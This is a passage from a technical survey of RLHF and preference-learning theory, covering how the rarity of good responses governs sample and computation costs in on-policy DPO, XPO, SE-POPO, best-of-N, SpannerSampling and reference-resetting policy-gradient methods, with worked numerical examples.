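|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 516 | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 475 | 95% |

Even an estimate that is off by more than half makes the second batch fifty times as informative as the first. After two batches, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.1. Reaching the same precision with pairs from the reference policy alone would take about 263,000 comparisons, instead of the 10,000 used here.

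An unlucky start can stop this growth. The excellent proofs have a 3% chance of winning four or fewer of the first ten votes. If they win four, the updated policy writes an excellent proof once in 57,000 attempts, and the next batch has a 16% chance of containing at least one.

The first batch may also contain no excellent proofs, which happens 13.5% of the time with 1,000 comparisons. If training then leaves the probability of an excellent proof unchanged, the next batch has the same chance of containing none, and both batches contain none only 1.8% of the time. But suppose a tenth of the flawed proofs are near misses with a reward of 0.8. The policy learns from the first batch to write near misses, and if the reward model treats excellent proofs as ordinary flawed ones, the probability of an excellent proof drops to about one in 300,000. Later batches are then less likely than the first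 to contain one. Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy limits this decline by keeping each comparison's chance of including an excellent proof at one in a thousand or higher.

### Two-stage mixed sampling

Zhao and colleagues prove that two rounds of labelling can be enough.

1. Draw m pairs from the reference policy, label them and fit a reward.
2. Compute the regularised optimum for that reward. This is the intermediate policy.
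3. Draw n new pairs from the intermediate policy and label them.
4. Refit the reward on all m + n comparisons and return its regularised optimum.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the method comes within ε of the optimum of the regularised objective when m is of order η²D² and n is of order η/ε. Here D² is the all-policy coverage coefficient based on reward functions. Coverage adds a separate term to the total, η²D² + η/ε, whereas the offline guarantee multiplies η/ε by its coverage coefficient.

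The first stage runs until the error in every reward is at most β. Any reward function between the final estimate and the truth then differs from the first estimate by at most 2β. A difference of this size changes a response's probability by at most a factor of e⁴, or about 55, because its weight and the normalizing constant can each change by a factor of up to e². The second-stage data therefore cover every policy on the path from the optimum to the returned policy. The remaining error then shrinks as η/n, by the exact formula for the shortfall.

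In the running example, D² is about 1,000, so at β = 0.1 the first stage needs on the order of 100,000 comparisons. For ε = 0.01, the second stage adds 1,000, while the offline formula gives about 957,000. For ε = 0.001, the two stages together need 110,000, compared with 9.6 million offline. When ε is above β, the two-stage method doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, because the first stage alone needs as many as the offline bound.

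Rarity still determines the length of the first stage. If excellent proofs share no features with other proofs, D² is about 1/p, so the method reduces the number of comparisons needed to refine an estimate but not the number needed to discover an excellent proof. The theorem also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and that the developers can compute each maximum-likelihood fit and each regularised optimum exactly. When Zhao and colleagues replace D² with the KL-ball coverage of Song and colleagues, coverage again multiplies the number of comparisons needed, and they leave open whether this is necessary. The method has a practical advantage because annotators work in only two sessions, and nobody has to retrain the model while they work.

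### Why each batch makes the next one better

The three rounds in the table had no long first stage and are closer to on-policy DPO. Kim and colleagues analyse its simplest form, in which the current policy generates n pairs in each round, annotators label them, and minimising the ordinary DPO loss on that batch alone gives the next policy.

The loss must use the original reference policy in every round. If each round used the previous policy as its reference, every round would multiply the odds by exp(reward gap/β), and K rounds would approach the optimum for a penalty of β/K. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would then produce the excellent proof 96% of the time, whereas the intended optimum produces it 0.73% of the time.

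Kim and colleagues base their coverage coefficient on feature variances. If the only feature marks excellent proofs, a policy that writes them with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q). The variance is 0.001 for the reference policy and 0.041 for the optimum at β = 0.1, which gives a coverage coefficient of about 42. After the first batch, the policy writes excellent proofs 5.5% of the time, so its variance is 0.052 and its coefficient is 0.8. The second batch therefore covers the optimum about fifty times better than the first.

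The general argument follows the distance r between the weights of the current policy and those of the regularised optimum. Let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within that distance. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is at most exp(2r). One round of DPO gives

(new distance)² ≤ (a constant factor) · C(r)/n

up to logarithms. A smaller distance lowers C(r), which makes the next distance smaller still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. It needs a large enough batch, because with a small n the new distance can exceed the old one. If R is the largest possible starting distance, n must be at least of order C(R). The error then falls by a constant factor in every round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size, a squared distance of order R²/n.

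The number of comparisons needed to bring the weights within ε of the optimum is, ignoring constants and most logarithms,

| Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Any offline method, in the worst case | at least C(R)/ε² |
| On-policy DPO | the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε) |

In the running example, R is 10 and C(10) is about 20,000. This is much more than 42 because the definition includes policies that overshoot and write excellent proofs almost every time, and these policies also produce few informative pairs. With ε = 0.1, the formulas give 2 million comparisons offline and about 92,000 on-policy.

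Kim and colleagues describe this as an exponential separation, since 1/ε² becomes log(1/ε). The description applies only to the factor that multiplies coverage. Both methods need about C(R) comparisons before they learn anything reliable, so on-policy DPO has no guarantee for a response that the first batch is unlikely to contain. The proof also assumes that

- policies are exponential in known features, and one of them is the optimum;
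- the optimum varies in every feature direction;
- rewards stay bounded as β changes, which keeps the logistic factor constant.

If C(r) grows fast enough with distance, each batch can be smaller than the one before, except for a large final batch. Kim and colleagues infer that developers should collect more labels early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

They also design a sampler that removes coverage from the bound. It draws half of the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance so that no response's reward is hard to predict from the data. Two rounds of order dR²/ε² comparisons each are then enough, where d is the number of features and ε measures error along the directions in which the optimal policy varies. The sampler can present responses that the reference policy almost never generates, but only because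 the theory assumes it can select any response directly. In practice, someone would have to write arare text, such as an excellent proof, before the sampler could select it. Computing the fixed distribution also requires solving a design problem over all possible responses to every prompt.

### Greedy sampling and logarithmic regret

Regret is the sum of the shortfalls of all the policies a learner uses during training. It matters when users receive those policies' responses. Without a KL penalty, regret over T rounds must grow at least as fast as √T in the worst case.

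*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a logarithmic bound with a simple procedure. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. After the annotator labels the pair, the learner refits the reward to all the data so far and switches to the regularised optimum for the new estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regularised regret satisfies

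regret ≤ (constant) · exp(η) · d_E · log(N·T/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension d_E adds up how far candidates can still disagree about each new comparison when they nearly agree on the earlier ones. It typically grows only logarithmically with T. The average shortfall therefore falls roughly as 1/T, which again gives the 1/ε rate.

The bound grows exponentially with η, as in the offline guarantee for greedy sampling. At β = 0.1, exp(η) is about 22,000. Earlier methods that deliberately overestimate uncertain rewards also have logarithmic regret, but without this factor.

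The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward is among the candidates. A similar bound holds for circular preferences. In simulations with six possible responses, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than the optimistic methods. But the simulations used η = 1, where no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely, so they did not test cases where a rare response matters.

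Greedy sampling will eventually find a response that has probability p under the reference policy, because half of the data keeps coming from that policy. This takes about 1/p rounds, roughly as long as sampling from the reference policy alone, so it is impractical for a proof with a one-in-a-billion probability.

### Why passive sampling can fail

All the methods so far, apart from the designed sampler, wait for a good response to appear by chance. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, and prove a lower bound for online DPO with only two possible responses. For every β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy such that, with constant probability, every policy in the first

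½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds falls short of the regularised optimum by at least 1/8. This number is only 6 at β = 0.05, but it is about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The better response has to be rarer at smaller β for the construction to work, so this is another form of the 1/p count. The same conclusion holds for offline DPO and for DPO with larger batches.

### The bonus in XPO

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, gives the policy a reason to try responses it has not seen. It starts from the same rearranged closed form as DPO, written here for one prompt:

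β log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(y) − V

Here V = β log Z is the best achievable score. If we substitute another policy π for π_β, we can solve for the best score that π implies. Averaging over responses from the reference policy gives

V_π = (a part that does not depend on π) − β · (average of log π(y) under π_ref)

A policy is therefore optimistic, meaning that it implies a high best score, when it gives low probability to the responses the reference policy usually writes. XPO rewards this optimism. Each round has three steps.

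1. The current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes another, ỹ.
2. An annotator labels the pair, which joins the dataset.
3. The next policy minimises the DPO loss on all the data plus α · (sum of log π(ỹ) over the reference responses so far).

The number α > 0 sets the strength of the bonus, and α = 0 gives ordinary online DPO with one response from the reference policy.

Suppose no excellent proof has appeared yet and β = 0.1. The reference policy and a policy that writes excellent proofs 96% of the time then fit the labels equally well, because both keep the same odds among flawed proofs. But the second policy gives flawed proofs much less probability, and its implied best score is higher by 0.31. The bonus therefore favours the second policy, and the next round is likely to contain an excellent proof. The bonus would equally favour a policy that writes some other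 rare but useless kind of proof. Those proofs would lose their comparisons or do no better than the familiar ones, and as these labels accumulated, the DPO loss would move the policy away from them.

The guarantee rests on an exact decomposition. Let e be the error of the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref) − r. Adding and subtracting the same average shows that

shortfall = β · (average of log π − log π_β under π_ref) + (average of e under π) − (average of e under π_ref)

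The bonus keeps the first term small or negative. The labels control the difference between the other two terms, because every pair contains one response from each policy.

### Coverability

The sample bound for XPO replaces coverage by the reference policy with coverability, which is coverage by the best possible data distribution:

C_cov = smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest π(y | x)/μ(y | x)

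The largest ratio is over all prompts, responses and policies in the class. If the proofs form just two groups, excellent and flawed, a μ that gives each group half the probability keeps every ratio at most 2, while the all-policy coefficient for the same problem can be as large as 1/p. For a prompt with 1,000 kinds of rare proof, any of which some policy in the class would write almost always, C_cov is about 1,000, whether each kind has a reference probability of one in a million or one in a billion. The number of comparisons XPO needs therefore depends on how many kinds of response might be the good one, and much less on how rare the good one is.

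Ignoring logarithms, XPO comes within ε of the regularised optimum after

(V_max + R_max)² · exp(4R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

comparisons, up to a constant. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, which must contain the optimum, and V_max/β is the largest log-ratio that any of them has with the reference policy. There is no factor of exp(1/β) and no coverage coefficient for the reference policy. The rate is 1/ε² at every penalty strength, so for a strong penalty and good coverage the methods above have better bounds.

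XPO can reach responses that the reference policy almost never produces if the policy class has enough structure. Without structure, C_cov can be as large as the number of possible responses. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in step 3, and Xie and colleagues expect finding it to become harder as β falls.

### Removing the exponential dependence on reward range

The factor exp(4R_max) is 55 when rewards span a range of 1 and about 500 million when they span 5. It arises because the logistic curve flattens, which does the most harm when the opponent is as weak as the reference policy. Chen and colleagues remove the exponential factor with the SE-POPO algorithm, which changes both the bonus and the opponent.

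The new bonus favours policies with a high predicted win rate against a chosen opponent, instead of a high predicted reward. Labels measure win rates directly, so the learner can bound its error in win rate without dividing by the slope of the curve. To turn this into a statement about reward, Chen and colleagues prove that if a response y is at most 1 better than the opponent's response y′, then

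r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

where y* is the best response. The conversion factor is now linear in R_max, but it requires a strong opponent.

SE-POPO builds that opponent in stages, starting with the reference policy. After T rounds of training against it, the learner's output becomes the next opponent, and this repeats about R_max times. Suppose the reference policy's responses are 10 below the best response, and each stage finds a response whose win rate is within 5 percentage points of the best response's.

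| Stage | Opponent's distance below the best | Best response's win rate | Win rate found | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 81% | 76% | 0.3 |

Getting within 0.3 of the best response in a single stage against the reference policy would require detecting a win-rate difference of 0.0016 percentage points.

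The resulting bound is of order d · R_max⁷ · log N/ε² comparisons, ignoring other logarithms. For R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while exp(4R_max) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The bound applies to average reward without the KL penalty, and β must shrink faster than 1/√T. The main theorem assumes that win rates are linear in d known features of each pair. A linear reward under the Bradley–Terry model does not imply this. Chen and colleagues extend the result to richer classes using a general complexity measure.

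The theorem accounts for rarity through the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy, which it assumes is moderate. For the excellent proof, this divergence is log(1/p), or 6.9 nats. SE-POPO can therefore learn very improbable responses in theory, under the same kind of structural assumption as XPO.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds, with a reward model in place of human annotators. On held-out prompts, the final win rates were 72.4% for iterative DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. Iterative DPO scored 62.4% after its first round, so fresh data added about ten points, while deliberate exploration added about one more. The differences were larger on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-corrected win rates were 36.1%, 38.2% and 40.1%, in the same order. The version of SE-POPO they tested omits the part of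 the bonus that would have required slow sampling during each update. They note that the remaining part encourages longer responses, as XPO's bonus does.

A further test supports their criticism of weak opponents. DPO's average reward rose from −3.35 in the second round to −0.02 in the third when the current policy wrote both responses in each pair, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 when the reference policy wrote one of them. (The printed table swaps the two third-round values, but the text and the main results support the order given here.) Xie and colleagues warn, though, that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration altogether when β is small. SE-POPO's staged opponents are a compromise between these two approaches.

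### Adding comparisons collected earlier

Developers often have a large set of old comparisons before they collect new ones. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds these old comparisons to XPO. In each round, the learner fits the new labels together with γ pairs drawn at random from the old dataset, and keeps XPO's exploration bonus. The method is different from the similarly named HyPO of Song and colleagues.

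For rewards that are linear in d features, the saving depends on d_hyb, the number of feature directions that the old data hardly cover. Coming within ε of the regularised optimum takes on the order of d · d_hyb/ε² new comparisons, ignoring logarithms and the usual exponential factor in the reward range. In the worst case, purely online and purely offline methods both need at least order d²/ε² comparisons. If there are 100 features and the old data cover 90 directions well, the new comparisons have to cover only the other 10, and the value given by the formula falls by a factor of ten.

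Old data can be useful even if they contain no good responses. Comparisons between mediocre proofs can establish the value of a lemma or a clear layout, so the new labels can be used to learn what distinguishes excellent proofs. But if no old proof has that distinguishing feature, finding it still requires exploration.

Bose and colleagues describe the hybrid method as provably better than using either old or new comparisons alone. Their analysis favors the hybrid method because the formula counts only new labels, and because they compare its result on a helpful dataset with the worst case for the other methods. In their simulation, they counted old and new comparisons equally. With 500 possible responses, 100 features and 500 old pairs, the hybrid method still came closer to the optimum than purely online or offline methods using the same total number of comparisons.

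### New responses without new labels

Standard RLHF scores fresh responses with a reward model and collects no new human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why this should help. Passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information about human preferences but can't add any, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any either.

They prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. Suppose the reward model can express exactly those rewards that are log-probabilities under some policy in the class. Fitting the reward and fitting the policy are then the same maximum-likelihood problem. If the best-fitting reward is log π, the policy proportional to exp(log π) is π, so the reinforcement-learning stage returns the policy that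 direct fitting would have found. This result uses an entropy bonus with weight 1 instead of the KL penalty. With a reference policy, RLHF and DPO also have the same optima if the policy class contains the best-fitting policies overall. Both results assume exact optimisation, and neither depends on coverage or on the number of comparisons. Clipping the reward model, as in the RLHF guarantee of Song and colleagues, breaks the first result's assumption about which rewards the model can express.

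Experiments on the TL;DR summarisation task contradict the prediction. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses the DPO loss throughout, so the methods differ only in their data. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones formed a new pair. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people.

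| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they could represent complicated ones. The reward model therefore finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning turns it into a policy. Together, the two stages search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies. A separate reward model has a similar advantage when rewards are sparse.

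If the explanation is right, the online advantage should vanish when writing is no harder than judging. The later version tests this in two ways. The first test limited summaries to two words, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second used word overlap with a hidden reference summary as the reward, so a perfect judge would need to know the reference. Online DPO scored 0.352 there, and offline DPO scored 0.354. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because both tests also changed the label source and one changed the output length.

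The equivalence theorem does not apply when annotators judge the new responses, because their labels add information. If the reward model already scores excellent proofs above flawed ones, training the policy against it can make excellent proofs common without more human labels. But if the reward model has learned to score the two alike, it will keep doing so however many responses the policy generates, until someone labels a pair that contains an excellent proof.

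## The cost of finding rare responses during optimisation

Even with an accurate reward model, the policy still has to learn to write the proofs that the model scores highly. This takes generated responses and gradient steps, and it can fail even when the learner has all the labels it needs. Most of the results below assume that the learner can look up the reward of any response it generates, so they apply to this second stage of RLHF and do not reduce the number of comparisons needed to learn the reward accurately.

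### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without any further training. It draws N responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If the scores are right, it returns an excellent proof unless all N draws are flawed, so N must be of order 1/p, as in the earlier count of draws. With p = 0.001, an even chance of success takes 693 draws and a 95% chance takes about 3,000.

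Choosing the best draw also moves the output away from the reference policy. Many papers give the resulting KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the N draws almost certainly all differ. It becomes far too high when N is large compared with 1/p, because the true divergence stops growing once the best response appears in almost every batch.

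In the running example, all flawed proofs have the same reward. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it keeps the proportions within each group, so its output is exactly the regularised optimum for some β. The table gives that β for each N.

| N | Chance of an excellent proof | KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound (nats) | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 693 | 50% | 2.8 | 5.5 | 0.145 |
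| 3,000 | 95% | 6.4 | 7.0 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 6.9 | 10.5 | 0.009 |

If every flawed proof had a slightly different reward, best-of-8 would have a KL divergence close to 1.2 nats, nearly all of it from choosing among flawed proofs.

Drawing more responses can do harm when the reward model is imperfect. Let v be its mean squared error under the reference policy. As with the earlier limit of √(ε/p), a mean squared error of v allows an error of about √(Nv) on responses with probability 1/N, and a batch of N often contains such a response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss is of order √(Nv). With v = 0.001 and N = 3,000, √(Nv) is about 1.7, which exceeds the reward range, so the average error does not limit the loss.

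Best-of-N also repeats its N draws for every new prompt. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the selected responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse this approach with the model's own log-probability as the reward. They prove that it uses samples as efficiently as possible in the worst case, provided the starting model covers the high-reward responses. Adapting the number of draws to each prompt can beat that limit, and an algorithm that deliberately explores can succeed without that coverage.

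### Separate counts for feedback and generation

Foster and colleagues study a learner that makes reward queries, which return feedback on a response, and sampling queries, which return a response from a model. In the weaker version of their framework, the learner can sample only from the reference policy. In the stronger version, it can sample from any policy proportional to π_ref · exp(θ·φ/β), where φ is a vector of d features and θ is a vector of weights the learner chooses. The learner sees a response's features only after sampling the response.

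They prove that coverage limits the number of sampling queries even in the stronger version. Suppose rewards differ by at most 1, and let C be the coverage coefficient of the regularised optimum. Any algorithm that works on all such problems must either make a number of reward queries equal to at least an eighth of the number of possible responses, or make at least order

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

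sampling queries. The hard case has one prompt and one hidden good response. A policy in the class is unlikely to write that response unless its weights already point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search over directions, which takes exponentially many attempts in d, or draw about C responses from the reference policy. For a one-in-a-thousand response, C is the smallest of the three terms once β is below about 0.07 and there are a few thousand features.

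XPO's guarantee shows that the number of labels has no such limit, but nobody knew how to carry out XPO's updates efficiently. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of labels low but uses more computation to generate responses.

1. Draw pairs of responses from the reference policy. Request rewards for a pair only if the difference between its two feature vectors is poorly covered by the pairs already kept.
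2. Fit the reward weights to all the feedback so far.
3. Build an exploratory policy from the fitted reward, ignoring any predicted reward difference that the kept pairs do not determine well.
4. Sample one response from this policy and one from the reference policy, request their rewards, and return to step 2.

The first step may examine millions of pairs, but it can keep only a limited number because d features allow only so many different directions. Step 3 keeps the exploratory policy within about a factor of C of the reference policy. The algorithm can then produce its responses by rejection sampling, in which it draws from the reference policy and accepts each draw with a probability that increases with its estimated reward.

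With a reward range of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, SpannerSampling needs d²/(β · min{ε, β}) reward queries. The number of sampling queries is the square of that number multiplied by C/β². C appears only in the formula for sampling queries. With 10 features and β = ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 reward queries and about 10 trillion generated responses for the excellent proof. The algorithm matches the lower bound only in the sense that its number of sampling queries is polynomial in C. Its final policy also uses rejection sampling, so each response to a user takes on the order of C draws. The main theorem uses numerical rewards, though Foster and colleagues say the method extends readily to comparisons.

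They also show that changing the training loss cannot achieve the same result. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, an algorithm that queries rewards only for samples from policies in the class, as XPO does, cannot have both a polynomial number of queries and a polynomial running time. This holds even if the running time may grow with exp(1/β). In the hard case, every policy almost always gives the same useless response unless its weights encode the solution to a difficult logic problem. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because its filtered policies lie outside the class.

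### Restarting from part of a response

So far, a learner has had to find the whole response in one draw. Suppose an excellent proof requires 20 good steps in a row, and the reference policy takes each one half the time. The complete proof has a probability of about one in a million, so the coverage coefficient can be a million, but the ratio at each step is only 2. Foster and colleagues have a second algorithm for which the work required depends on the step-by-step ratio. The algorithm must be able to restart generation from any partial response, and the optimal policy must have the same token-by-token form as the policies in the class. A reward that is linear in the features does not ensure the second condition.

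*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) constructs KL-regularised problems with a reward only at the end, in which a learner needs far more generated responses if it cannot restart from chosen prefixes. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) studies gradient training of a linear model that writes one token at a time. With a reward only for the finished response, training efficiently makes responses more likely if the starting model already covers them, but going beyond those can take a number of reward queries exponential in the length of the response. With accurate rewards for each step, the number of queries needed depends on how likely the starting model is to choose the correct tokens, and it scales better with length.

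### How pretraining provides coverage

These costs depend on p, which comes largely from pretraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that predicting the next token gives a model useful coverage even when its prediction loss does not show it. They measure coverage by

Cov_N = probability that π_D(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where π̂ is the trained model and y is a response from the data distribution π_D. Cov_N is therefore the share of the data to which the model gives less than about 1/N of the correct probability. If we replace π_D with a policy that solves the task, this share is also, up to constants, the reward that best-of-N loses relative to that policy.

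A small KL divergence between the data and the model implies good coverage, but the bound is weak:

Cov_N ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π̂)/log(N/e)

If the divergence is 5 nats over a whole response, the bound guarantees a coverage failure below 10% only when N exceeds 10²². The divergence tends to grow with response length, so longer responses appear to need exponentially more draws.

Chen and colleagues prove a better bound that has no explicit dependence on length. The maximum-likelihood model satisfies, roughly,

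Cov_N ≤ (complexity of the model class)/(n · log N) + (coarse complexity)/n

where n is here the number of training examples. A model that gives a training example less than 1/N of its correct probability loses at least log N in log-likelihood on that example. If it did this on many examples, its total likelihood would be too low for it to be the best fit. The coarse term allows for responses so rare that the training data may miss them, and it counts only large differences between models.

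This coarse term matters most for rare responses. Suppose one document in a thousand has some valuable property, and a model learns the property's frequency from 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents has it. The fitted model then gives the property probability zero, and the KL divergence is infinite, yet Cov_N is only 0.001. Average coverage can therefore look excellent even when the model cannot produce the responses a developer wants.

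Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that responses drawn from the data distribution already solve the task reasonably often. If they succeed 10% of the time, a coverage failure of 0.01 could lower the success probability by up to 0.1. If they succeed 0.1% of the time, the coverage failure must be below 0.0001 to keep the same limit on the loss. Their theory of how a model inherits coverage from its training data doesn't explain how a model comes to write proofs that those data almost never contain.

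### How training can lose a good response

A policy can also start with good coverage and lose it during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the average over prompts of 1/(probability of a best response). If that probability is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.001 for the other half, the measure is 505, even though the model gives a best response about 5% of the time overall. The share of prompts on which best-of-N fails is at most this measure divided by N.

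The theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that underlies PPO and GRPO. At each step, REINFORCE changes the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases the objective. To isolate the optimisation problem, the theorem assumes that the algorithm has exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for every response. For any ε up to 1/64, there is a single prompt with the following responses.

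| Response | Reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The initial coverage measure is 6, so best-of-17 finds the best response 95% of the time. REINFORCE starts from the reference policy and uses a learning rate α of at most 1/5, with any KL penalty towards that policy or none. Suppose that from step T onwards its average reward stays within ε of the maximum. Then at some earlier step the probability of the best response lies between

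⅓ · exp(−1/(4√ε)) and 7 · exp(−1/(4√ε))

The average reward rises throughout the fall to this level. The total number of steps is also exponentially large:

T ≥ exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 · α · √ε)

| ε | Probability of the best response at that step | Steps needed when α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | between 1 in 8,100 and 1 in 390 | at least 680 |
| 0.0001 | between 1 in 220 billion and 1 in 10 billion | at least 57 billion |

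Without a penalty, the lower bound on T grows as exp(1/(16ε)). At ε = 0.001 and α = 0.2, the bound is about 4 × 10²⁵ steps.

The cause is that a policy-gradient step changes the score of each response by

α · (its probability) · (its reward − the average reward)

when there is no penalty. Take ε = 0.01, so that the initial average reward is 0.49. The first step raises the score of the best response by 0.085α and that of the runner-up by 0.16α. The runner-up has a slightly lower reward but is twice as common, so it gains nearly twice as much. It then becomes more common still, which increases its next gain. Average reward rises because both responses replace worthless ones. By the time the runner-up has most of the probability, the best response is so rare that its score hardly changes. If its probability is p, recovery takes about 1/(6εαp) steps.

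Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. The theorem uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the failure. With sampled gradients, the best response would also have to appear in a batch before its reward could affect training.

In this construction, a policy stuck on the runner-up loses only 3ε of reward, or 0.0003 when ε = 0.0001, which few developers would notice. The theorem shows that reaching very high accuracy can take exponentially long, but not that REINFORCE loses much reward. Huang and colleagues also ran an example with a larger reward gap. The best response had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, while the runner-up had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3. After a long plateau, REINFORCE reached an average reward of 0.99 at step 7,364.

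### Why a fixed reference does not prevent collapse

The KL penalty seems designed to stop a policy from abandoning what the reference policy does often, but it must be weak if the final policy is to earn nearly the highest reward. In the theorem's example, the reference policy makes the runner-up twice as likely as the best response. To come within ε of the maximum reward, the optimal policy must make the best response at least twice as likely as the runner-up. The odds must change by at least a factor of four, so by the log-odds formula β can be at most 3ε/log 4.

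A penalty this weak does little to protect the best response. A policy that always gives the runner-up has a KL divergence of 1.1 nats from the reference policy, compared with 1.8 for one that always gives the best response, so the penalty slightly favours the runner-up. As the policy gives the best response less often, the penalty's incentive to restore it grows, but only with the logarithm of the lost probability. The gradient multiplies this incentive by the response's probability, which shrinks much faster than the incentive grows.

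### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose moving the reference. Their framework, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), repeats two steps.

1. Make the current policy the new reference policy.
2. Train for a while on reward minus a fairly strong KL penalty towards this new reference.

As with on-policy DPO when the reference moves, T exact rounds reach the regularised optimum for the original reference at penalty strength β/T. A single optimisation at that strength has the same target but takes a different path. Each exact round raises the odds of the best response against every worse one, so that response's probability never falls. The strong penalty also keeps each round's target close to its starting point, so the gradient does not vanish.

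On-policy DPO must avoid accumulating distance from the original model across resets, but APMD relies on this accumulation because it is designed to maximise average reward. After many resets, APMD's penalty no longer limits the total distance, so a developer who wants that limit has to stop early or enforce it separately.

Real training can only approximate the optimum of each round. Huang and colleagues prove that the method still works if every round ends within a KL divergence of

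1/(64 · C_base · T² · log(eT))

of its target, where C_base is the starting model's coverage measure. The final shortfall in average reward is then at most β · log(2C_base)/T. On most prompts, every policy along the way gives the best responses at least half their original probability. The tolerance is very strict, though. With C_base = 1,000 and ten rounds, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats, and "most prompts" means at least 72% of them.

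They then show that several simplified training methods can meet the requirement. In the table, d is the number of features, ε is the allowed shortfall in average reward, and the bounds omit constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards.

| Method | What each round optimises | Gradient steps | Scored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Reward minus KL, reusing a batch of responses | C_base/ε³ | d · C_base/ε³ |
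| PPO-Lite | The same, with limits on probability ratios | no general bound | C_base · log(number of policies)/ε³ |
| KimiPO | Squared error between log-ratios and rewards above the prompt's average | C_base^(5/4)/ε^(7/2) | d · C_base^(5/4)/ε^(7/2) |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Squared error in reward differences between two responses | C_base/ε³ | C_base/ε³ |

PPO-NoClip and PPO-Lite are simplified versions of PPO and GRPO. Both reuse a batch of responses from the current reference, weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A few large ratios could dominate the estimate, so PPO-Lite clips them to limit their effect. PPO-Lite's guarantee for general policies assumes that some procedure solves each round accurately, so it bounds the number of samples but not the number of gradient steps.

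KimiPO follows the method used to train the Kimi language models. It fits β · log(π/π_t), where π_t is the latest reference, to the reward minus the average reward for the prompt. The exact formula requires a different baseline, so using the average introduces an error, and KimiPO needs a stronger penalty and more rounds to control it. Rebel-OnPolicy compares two responses to the same prompt, which cancels the baseline as DPO cancels Z(x).

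Apart from the PPO-Lite result, these guarantees assume that the reward is linear in the same fixed features as the policy's scores. All of the methods still need more computation when good responses are rarer. With C_base = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, C_base/ε³ is a million, while best-of-N needs about 3,000 draws for one prompt. Resets preserve the starting model's chance of producing a good response, so training takes a polynomial number of steps instead of an exponential one.

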